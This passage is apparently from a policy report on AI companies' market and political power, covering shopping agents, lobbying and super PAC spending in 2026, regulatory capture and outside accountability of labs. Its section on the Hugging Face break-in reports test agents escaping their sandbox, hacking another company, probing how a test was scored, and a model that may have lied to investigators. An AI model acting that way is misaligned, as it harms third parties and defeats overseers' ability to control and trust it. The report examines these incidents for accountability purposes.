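Agents could also make online markets more competitive. Most people don't compare 20 shops before buying boots, so they go to a familiar marketplace, and sellers pay to be there. An agent can make that comparison in minutes.

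Suppose a seller lists a pair of boots for $100 on a marketplace and keeps $85 after paying a $15 fee. The seller could offer the same boots on its own website for $92. The buyer would save $8 and the seller would keep an extra $7, ignoring any difference in delivery costs. Few shoppers would find that offer on their own, but a good agent would. The marketplace might respond by lowering its fee or by demoting sellers that charge less elsewhere.

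Open standards would make it cheaper for a start-up's agent to reach many shops, because the start-up wouldn't need to negotiate with each one. Switching agents can also be easy at first, when it takes little more than installing another app and adding a card. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, from ICLE, a think tank generally sceptical of competition regulation, argues that AI applications may change the role of digital middlemen and that rules written for today's platforms could soon be out of date. It accepts that concerns about the incumbents remain important.

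The hopeful case depends on these conditions lasting. An agent becomes harder to leave once it has learned its owner's shoe size, budget and travel habits, or can use their email and calendar. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* argues that today's major platforms also championed openness while they were growing, then became more closed once they dominated their markets.

Agents could also weaken one gatekeeper and create another. In *AI Agents under the DMA*, Bostoen and Krämer distinguish the risk that an operating system's owner shuts out rival agents from the risk that powerful agents become gatekeepers themselves. If shoppers moved from Amazon's search box to ChatGPT, Amazon would lose power, but sellers might pay OpenAI instead.

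### What data would settle the question

The most useful figure would be the share of each agent's customers who also use another agent or buy directly from shops. Sellers can refuse high fees if that share stays high as agents become popular. If it falls, agents are becoming gatekeepers, even if several remain. Surveys could measure how many agents people use, but shops' sales records from before and after a shop leaves an agent would be better evidence.

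Researchers could also learn from fees, provided they count everything a shop pays to reach a customer. A new 3 percent agent commission would leave shops better off if it replaced 10 percent in advertising, but worse off if they had to pay both.

Researchers could test whether agents favour sellers that pay commissions by giving an agent the same request many times, with two equally good offers, and randomly varying which seller pays. If the agent picks the paying seller much more than half the time, the commission is influencing its choice. A similar test could check whether an agent favours its owner's shops over independent ones.

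Defaults need a different test, because people may use the agent already on their phone out of habit or because they like it. When a phone maker changes the default agent, researchers could count how many users switch back. If few do and the new agent is no better, the default itself strongly influences which agent people use.

Retailers' decisions about which agents to admit would show whether the market is open to newcomers. A retailer that blocks every agent may be worried about security or advertising income. But if large retailers admit agents from OpenAI and Google and block equally secure ones from start-ups, the open standards will have done little for competition.

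## How does economic power become political influence?

AI companies influence politics by lobbying officials, drafting laws, hiring people from government, spending on elections and paying for research. Governments also have their own reasons to protect an industry that drives economic growth. It is easy to show that companies use these channels but much harder to show that they get what they want. In the United States, they have lost several large fights since 2025.

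Concentration makes lobbying more worthwhile for individual firms. Suppose a $10 million campaign would win a rule worth $40 million to an industry. A firm that gets 30 percent of the benefit gains $12 million, so it has reason to pay for the whole campaign. A firm that gets 2 percent gains only $800,000 and will probably wait for someone else to pay. Individual members of the public have even less at stake. If the rule costs 100 million people 50 cents each, they lose $50 million in total, more than the industry gains, but few of them will write a letter to oppose it.

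### Lobbying and drafting laws

American companies must report how much they spend lobbying the federal government and which subjects they raise, but not what they ask for. OpenAI reported $1.76 million for 2024, nearly seven times its 2023 total, and Meta reported more than $24 million. These sums are small for companies that spend billions on data centres, and they exclude state-level lobbying.

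The political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006) that lobbyists mostly help legislators who already agree with them. The lobbyists supply research, draft text for bills and other labour that a small legislative office can't afford.

In December 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in unusual detail how he had tried to influence SB 1047, a safety bill for the largest AI models that California's legislature had considered two years earlier. According to 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), Amodei thought the bill was almost certain to fail unless at least one large AI company stayed neutral. He wrote several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsor, drafted most of a letter proposing amendments and telephoned the governor.

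The legislature adopted some of Anthropic's proposals, but the governor vetoed the bill. Amodei says Anthropic has since pushed for laws in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts that are stronger than California's later safety law, and that it played a key role in passing one in Illinois.

### Moving between companies and government

People also carry influence with them when they move between industry and government. Sriram Krishnan left the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and became a White House adviser on AI. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the government's AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, later led safety work at the same institute, and is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

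Clients pay lobbyists for political connections. In *Revolving Door Lobbyists* (2012), Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their revenue when that senator left office. Their expertise hadn't changed, so clients must have been paying partly for access.

That study predates the AI boom, and people also move between labs and government for a more innocent reason. Few people understand frontier models well, and many who do have worked at a lab. A government that refused to hire them would know less about the companies it regulates.

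### Money in the 2026 midterms

Super PACs are American political groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate with them. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, cites a count by the tracker Tech Influence Watch, which found that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 election cycle. Most of the money came from two opposing networks:

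| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Major backers | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each), OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna | Anthropic |
| Largest fight, a New York primary | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

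Bores, a state legislator, had co-written New York's AI safety law. He lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore helped defeat an opponent but didn't get a friendlier candidate in his place. Bores later said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue.

The Intercept analysed election filings and found that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026). It counted $21.3 million of that in Bores's race, slightly less than the figures in the table. By late October, only 5 percent of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says violates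 disclosure rules.

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats. Money rarely changes who wins a safe seat, but it may give the donor access to someone who will be in Congress anyway. The most the group spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline," won the race.

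Most Republicans backed by either network lost, according to Fortune's tally of the closest races. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* that Tomorrow Together, a smaller group that supports candidates who want to regulate AI and data centres, won all six races it entered. Leading the Future started with about $100 million in August 2025 and ended the cycle with just over $20 million. In October, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

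These results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Democrats took both chambers of Congress. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reports that they flipped at least seven Republican Senate seats. Many Republicans would have lost no matter who paid for their advertising. In one poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but more voters cited other issues, such as corruption and the cost of living.

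A super PAC can also influence legislators it never spends money on. A legislator who sees even a one-in-five chance of facing an $8 million campaign may decide to avoid AI bills, and a single fund can worry hundreds of legislators at once. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) expects members of Congress to be less afraid of the industry's groups after the defeat in South Carolina.

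### Funding research and advice

Legislators and regulators get much of their technical advice from researchers, many of whom are employed or funded by AI companies. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that the share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry co-author rose from 22 percent in 2000 to 38 percent in 2020. Industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 percent in 2010 to 96 percent in 2021.

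Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* shows the same trend in more recent figures. Industry produced nearly 90 percent of notable AI models in 2024, up from 60 percent in 2023. "Notable" models are a broader group than the largest ones, so the two sets of figures can't be read as one continuous series. The report also found that universities were still the main source of the most highly cited research, so academics have kept more influence over ideas than over models.

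Companies also fund academics directly. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites a 2020 study, *The Grey Hoodie Project*, which found that a large majority of the computer science faculty it examined had at some point worked for or received money from big technology companies. The study compared this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. But tobacco companies were disputing evidence that their product killed people, while a technology company's grant may pay for work unrelated to regulation. A better test would be whether funded researchers reach different conclusions about regulation than similar researchers without company funding.

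Undisclosed ties are a clearer problem. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* criticises an article that called for evidence-based AI policy. Five of its 17 authors had links to for-profit companies that the article didn't disclose, and one was Meta's vice-president of AI research. A seemingly neutral request for better evidence before passing a law can favour companies that would prefer no law, especially when they control access to the models researchers need to study.

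### Growth and retirement savings

Companies can also have influence without asking for anything or making threats. The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *The Market as Prison* (1982) that governments avoid policies that discourage investment because they expect slower growth and fewer jobs to follow.

The AI boom has given the American government plenty of reason for such caution. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of American economic growth in the first half of 2025, although it made up about 4 percent of the economy. The figure overstates how much the country depended on AI, because it includes equipment for other uses and doesn't subtract imported chips. Without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices might also have been lower, which would have helped other industries.

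Retirement savings create a similar pressure. In *Your 401(k) Is Propping Up the AI Bubble*, Lee (2026) argues that Americans' savings depend so heavily on about a dozen technology companies that it is politically difficult to adopt rules that might lower those companies' value. Many people invest their 401(k)s, which are retirement accounts set up by employers, in index funds.

If big technology companies make up 35 percent of an index fund and a new law cuts their value by 10 percent, a saver with $100,000 in the fund loses $3,500. The loss appears on the saver's next statement, while any accident the law prevents goes unnoticed.

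The argument is stronger for some rules than for others. A rule that makes companies delay a dangerous model immediately costs their shareholders money. A competition rule that lowers cloud prices costs savers less, because index funds also own shares in many of the cloud companies' customers. If the cloud companies lose $10 billion in profit and other companies in the fund save $8 billion, the saver's overall loss is much smaller than the loss on technology shares alone. Many voters also own no shares.

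*What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) reports that technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms. Investors may have feared other things from a Democratic Congress besides regulation. The fall also came after the election, so it doesn't show how voters would have weighed their savings against new rules. If the new Congress weakens its AI bills because of falling share prices, that will be much better evidence for Lee's argument.

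### The fight over state AI laws

The industry has used most of these channels in the fight over preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The industry's opponents object mainly to ceilings.

Supporters of preemption say that complying with many different state laws is expensive, especially for small companies. If each state's rules cost $200,000 a year to follow, complying in 20 states would cost $4 million a year, which is trivial for OpenAI but could ruin a start-up. This argument is weaker for safety laws that apply only to the largest developers. Critics add that Congress has been slow to write its own rules, so overriding state laws could leave no rules at all.

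Several large technology companies lobbied for a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. By November, Republican lawmakers were again looking for support for similar language (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, and the privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt at preemption since then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

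In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a compromise draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years. One safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July the two introduced the FRONTIER Act, which became the main AI safety bill in Congress.

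### Anthropic's leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, describes its main provisions:

- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people.
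- The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.
- The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.
- Independent evaluators would register with the department and check the labs' models. If they found an imminent risk, they would have 72 hours to report it.
- The bill would override some state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

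AI safety advocates, who had often been Anthropic's allies, were among the harshest critics. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than under existing law. He thought Anthropic had put its business interests ahead of its concern for safety.

Much of the criticism concerned the evaluators, who would need no licence. Labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, warned that evaluators would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. The payment rule wouldn't prevent this, because a lab that disliked a report could pay the full fee and hire a more lenient evaluator next time.

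Anthropic has described the draft AI safety bill in different ways. In October, a spokesperson told Politico that the bill represented the company's published framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on" (reprinted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). Anthropic also told lawmakers that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it.

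In December, Amodei said the draft was never a serious attempt to pass a law and that he hadn't read it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that he said some congressional offices had asked for the text and that his team had gone further than it was supposed to. He took responsibility for the mistakes.

Even a company's unfinished draft bill can influence a law, because legislators may use it as a starting point. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that people take a circulated bill as what the company is asking for. If the company closest to the safety movement asks for weak rules, legislators can present anything slightly stronger as tough. But when Anthropic's draft leaked, Anthropic lost support and had to promise changes, so the draft's influence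 probably depended on it staying private.

The midterms have made a stronger bill more likely. The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. With those numbers, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, so Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives if everyone votes. The views of Trump and anyone who can persuade him therefore still matter a great deal.

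### Studies of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. *Law Proofing the Future*, a 2026 legal paper, argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, AI companies know far more than regulators, and a few of these companies hold most of the resources. The paper also warns that hastily passed laws can make capture more likely.

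Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. They counted how many interviews mentioned each channel:

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing information | 9 |
| Status and prestige | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

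The experts mainly worried that capture would lead to weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals over others. The counts show which channels the experts noticed, not how well each one works. A channel that operates quietly might be effective but come up in few interviews.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) searched news articles published around the time of large global AI events for 27 established patterns of corporate capture, and found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over how people talk and think about AI, and "elusion of law", which includes both violations and disputed interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law. Companies and governments most often justified this conduct by saying that regulation stifles innovation, that it creates red tape, or that the national interest requires lighter regulation.

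The study collects 249 instances in one place, but they come from events that journalists chose to cover, so they can't show how common capture is. A chief executive who says that regulation stifles innovation may be trying to weaken a law, expressing a sincere belief, or doing both. A newspaper report of the statement also doesn't show that any policy changed.

### How far has capture gone?

Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter standard for proving capture in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). A researcher has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it towards the industry's interest, and that the industry acted deliberately to cause the change. The AI industry's effort to override state laws easily meets the third condition. But Congress had not passed a law overriding them by early December 2026, so the effort did not yet meet the second.

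AI companies also fund opposing sides, which is hard to explain if they control policy. OpenAI's president and Anthropic paid for rival networks, and Amodei gave another $1 million of his own money to a super PAC that favours regulation, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*. Companies could still capture the debate if proposals that would hurt all of them had no rich supporters. But voters don't seem to need such supporters, since they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November.

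Rules with high fixed costs can protect large companies, and some people suspect that safety rules are meant to keep out competitors. After Amodei's post in December, critics accused him of supporting strict regulation to hurt open-weight models that compete with Anthropic's. But according to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors in recent decades, though they have often turned existing rules to their advantage. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed were more worried about too little regulation than too much.

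A company may also support a rule both because it believes in it and because it would profit from it. The economist Bruce Yandle used the phrase "bootleggers and Baptists" for alliances between people with these two motives. Baptists supported American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays on moral grounds, while bootleggers liked having no legal competition for a day. Anthropic could have both motives, so it is hard to judge its sincerity from the text of a bill it supports. Support for rules that would hurt the company more than its rivals is a better sign. By that standard, supporting a law that lets the government delay the most advanced model is more convincing than supporting one that mainly adds paperwork for everybody.

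Companies that want no new rules get their way whenever Congress does nothing. The industry failed to get a ban on state AI laws in 2025, but Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI by the end of 2026. Lobbying may have contributed to that, though Congress is also slow to pass laws on subjects where no industry is spending millions.

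## Can outsiders hold frontier AI developers to account?

Outsiders can hold frontier AI developers only partly to account, and mostly after something has gone wrong. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, a developer has to explain its conduct to a body that can question it, judge it and expose it to consequences. Labs now publish a good deal about their models, and American states have begun taking them to court. Judgement is the weakest of these elements, because outside experts usually see only what a lab agrees to show them.

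### What developers disclose

With each new model, most leading labs publish a system card, which describes how they tested the model and what risks they found. The labs choose the tests and write up the results themselves.

A group of academic researchers scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models, including training data, computing power, risks and use. The average score in the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), was about 40, down from 58 the year before. The two years aren't fully comparable because the researchers revised their criteria and added companies.

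Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that IBM came first in a transparency index of AI companies, with a score of 95. xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14, among the lowest in the index's history. Neither disclosed anything about its training data, its models' risks or its efforts to reduce them. Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for leading labs, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little to gain from a high one.

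Companies that sell mainly to other businesses disclose much more than other AI developers. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the four such companies averaged around five times as many points as the other nine on questions about how they build their models. Business customers may be asking for this information before they buy. The index measures how much companies disclose, not how safe their models are.

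Securities filings are more reliable in one respect, because investors can sue over false or misleading statements. Anthropic's prospectus revealed purchase commitments and voting arrangements that the public couldn't previously examine in such detail. But a prospectus only has to cover what matters to investors, so a company can list misbehaving AI agents as a general business risk without saying how often it has lost control of one.

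The public knows least about models that labs use only internally. California requires large developers to send its Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from such use. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses, according to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*. Under the bill text published by the law firm Sidley, developers can submit them confidentially, so independent researchers can't check them.

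### What the laws require

Three laws now set the main duties of frontier developers:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for general-purpose models, with fines from August 2026 |
| Who has the heaviest duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | The same | Providers of models that pose "systemic risk" |
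| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Publish safety protocols and disclose ownership | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks and keep the models secure |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or sooner if lives are in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

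SB 53 mostly lets developers write their own safety rules and penalises them for breaking those rules. A developer can include the required report on a new model in its system card, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report must describe any role outside parties played in assessing the risks, but the law doesn't require developers to involve them.

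New York amended its frontier AI law in March 2026 to bring it closer to California's. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) identifies incident response, ownership disclosure, penalties and oversight as the main areas where the two laws still differ. New York's law gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). That department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience questioning large companies that are reluctant to answer.

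The American fines are tiny compared with the revenue of the largest labs. Anthropic's revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 works out at about $7.7 million an hour. At that rate, it took in the equivalent of California's maximum fine for one violation in about eight minutes, and of New York's $3 million fine in 23 minutes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that New York's original law had allowed fines of $10 million and then $30 million. Anthropic would have taken in $30 million in about four hours.

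The EU's maximum fine, 3 percent of annual revenue, is far larger than the American maximum for a single violation. If Anthropic had annual revenue of $68 billion, four times its third-quarter revenue, the EU maximum would be about $2 billion, or 11 days' revenue. Regulators often fine companies much less than the law allows. American fines can also add up if a company commits many violations.

### Who can judge a lab's conduct

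To hold frontier AI developers to account, an outside organisation needs access to their models, the skill to test them and enough independence to publish unfavourable findings, and few organisations have all three.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models from several leading labs before their release. It has expert staff and public funding, but the labs give it access under voluntary agreements, and it can't block a release. The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers, since it can demand information and run its own evaluations of models on the European market. It is less clear whether those powers cover research models that labs only use internally.

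METR, an American nonprofit, measures what AI models can do on their own and whether they act against their developers' wishes. It doesn't accept payment from labs for its independent assessments, which removes one reason to be lenient. But it depends on labs for access, and a lab that dislikes a report can refuse access the next time.

California is trying to create a profession of AI auditors. Two laws that the governor signed in September 2026 set criteria for independent AI verification organisations and require a public agency to set up a register of auditors by January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the laws cover. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), a software trade association objected that the laws would create California-specific rules while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI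 supported both laws.

These audits check whether a company's internal controls comply with state law. If the law requires little, a developer can pass an honest audit and still take large risks.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, shut it down and announced it on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

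OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its own data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence against its own agents, and it publicly took responsibility on 21 July. The attack had peaked more than a week earlier. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found that OpenAI's own report showed how inadequate its monitoring had been. OpenAI acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

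The first explanation therefore came from the victim's security team. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker security, the public might have learned of the break-in much later or not at all.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) explains that theft of a model or loss of control over one must cause death or injury to count as a "critical safety incident". Other incidents count if they cause catastrophic harm. At a legislative hearing in August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local. The law also expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

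Even if the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to tell the emergency office, not the public. The office publishes only an annual summary that combines incidents and leaves out companies' names. California has stricter rules for ordinary data breaches, which companies have to disclose publicly.

### Who investigated, and on what terms

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to examine what had happened. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms unusually openly in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested.

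The agreement left out three things a regulator would probably ask about first: the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its internal investigation and its planned fixes. The investigators also couldn't examine a fourth, whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's premises instead of the planned two. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth roughly $400,000 by their estimate. They said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. One deletion they noted concerned how OpenAI had trained and used the main model involved.

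METR has separately described the access that a proper investigation needs, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators at OpenAI had some of it:

| Access METR recommends | Access at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved | They could run GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
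| Read complete transcripts | They had about 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | They spoke with nine researchers in some depth |
| Search the training data | Outside the agreed scope |

OpenAI said the internal model wasn't available to its own researchers either, so not every restriction was an attempt to keep outsiders out.

Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), so the investigators needed AI to analyse them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they didn't notice for some time, and they couldn't rule out that it had lied to them. They thought a similar investigation would have been impossible in the time available without AI.

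The investigation still corrected OpenAI's first public account. OpenAI had said its agents were looking for the answers to a test, but the investigators concluded that most of the agents were trying to learn how the test was scored. Investigators working under restrictive terms can therefore correct a company's account, but they can't tell the public whether the company has fixed the problem unless they are allowed to check.

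A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* thought OpenAI was taking credit for an independent investigation after demanding "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. The board can issue subpoenas and publishes its own conclusions about the cause of a crash. It can't fine an airline, but other authorities can act on its findings, and that is enough to meet Bovens's definition.

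### What changed afterwards

OpenAI said it was isolating its tests more thoroughly, restricting the agents' internet access and monitoring them more closely. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. One company's disclosure may have made it easier for the others to admit their own problems, or riskier to stay silent.

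As that headline suggests, OpenAI also asked California for a stricter law. In *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, Kuang (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies in September to develop AI safety regulations, two years after he vetoed a tougher bill. In November his office announced its next steps on mandatory standards and oversight in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026).

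Mandatory rules would matter because companies can reverse voluntary improvements. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain danger points.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the incident and served OpenAI with a subpoena on 30 September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). On 16 November, he sued OpenAI's commercial company and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to oversee it.

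Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its safety practices. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of them, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

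The complaint also accuses OpenAI of obstructing the investigation. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that OpenAI allegedly answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. Three researchers whom OpenAI invited had received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. If the complaint is accurate, a state with subpoena powers initially got less than the invited researchers did. Unlike the researchers, however, the state can now ask a judge to order OpenAI to produce documents.

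OpenAI says it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem and has published detailed reports. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that a company spokesperson said the lawsuit appears to single OpenAI out for a challenge every major lab has identified. The disclosures by Anthropic and Meta support the point that other labs have also lost control of models, but they don't rebut the allegation that OpenAI misled people about its own safeguards.

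The possible penalty depends on how the court counts violations. California wants up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If each of 80 incidents counted once against both defendants, the total would be:

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could instead count each time someone received a misleading statement. California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, in a case where the courts counted a very large number of separate communications. OpenAI has far more users than Johnson & Johnson had pelvic mesh patients, so this method could produce an enormous sum.

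Bonta also wants a court to make OpenAI surrender profits from the alleged violations and change its practices. An order to change its practices could matter more than the fines, because a judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying it. But part of the case relies on public-nuisance law, which traditionally covers harms such as pollution. California cities and counties used it successfully against makers of lead paint, but a California judge rejected a similar claim against opioid makers in 2021. No court has yet ruled on the allegations against OpenAI.

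Other states are suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida sued first, in June 2026, according to its Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). Boone counts at least eight states with such cases. Courts are slow, but they can make a company answer questions under oath and impose a remedy it doesn't want, so they come closest to meeting all of Bovens's conditions.

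### Insurers, customers and staff

Insurers could discipline labs by inspecting their safeguards and charging careless labs more. They have done this in other dangerous industries, and did it for steam boilers in the nineteenth century. It works best when an insurer has seen enough accidents to estimate the risk. But insurers have little experience with runaway AI agents, and several have tried to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A lab with tens of billions of dollars in cash can also bear many losses itself instead of insuring against them.

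Business customers can leave a lab quickly, because several labs offer good models and many contracts don't commit customers for long. They are more likely to leave over price, performance or a leak of their own data than over harm to others. In this dispute, Hugging Face was OpenAI's supplier, not its customer, and cancelling OpenAI's account would have done OpenAI very little harm.

Employees may know about problems long before anyone else. SB 53 protects some staff who report serious dangers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Another engineer who found the same evidence might have to rely on weaker general laws. Staff can also threaten to resign together, although OpenAI's employees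 used that threat in 2023 to bring back a chief executive the board had dismissed.

### The defence department against Anthropic

As a customer, the US government can also punish a lab. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the defence department in July 2025, but the two later disagreed about how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the department wouldn't use it for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the department wanted to use it for all lawful purposes.

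After the talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* that the government usually applies this label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments. The restrictions affect the military and also defence contractors, who can't use Claude in their work for the department.

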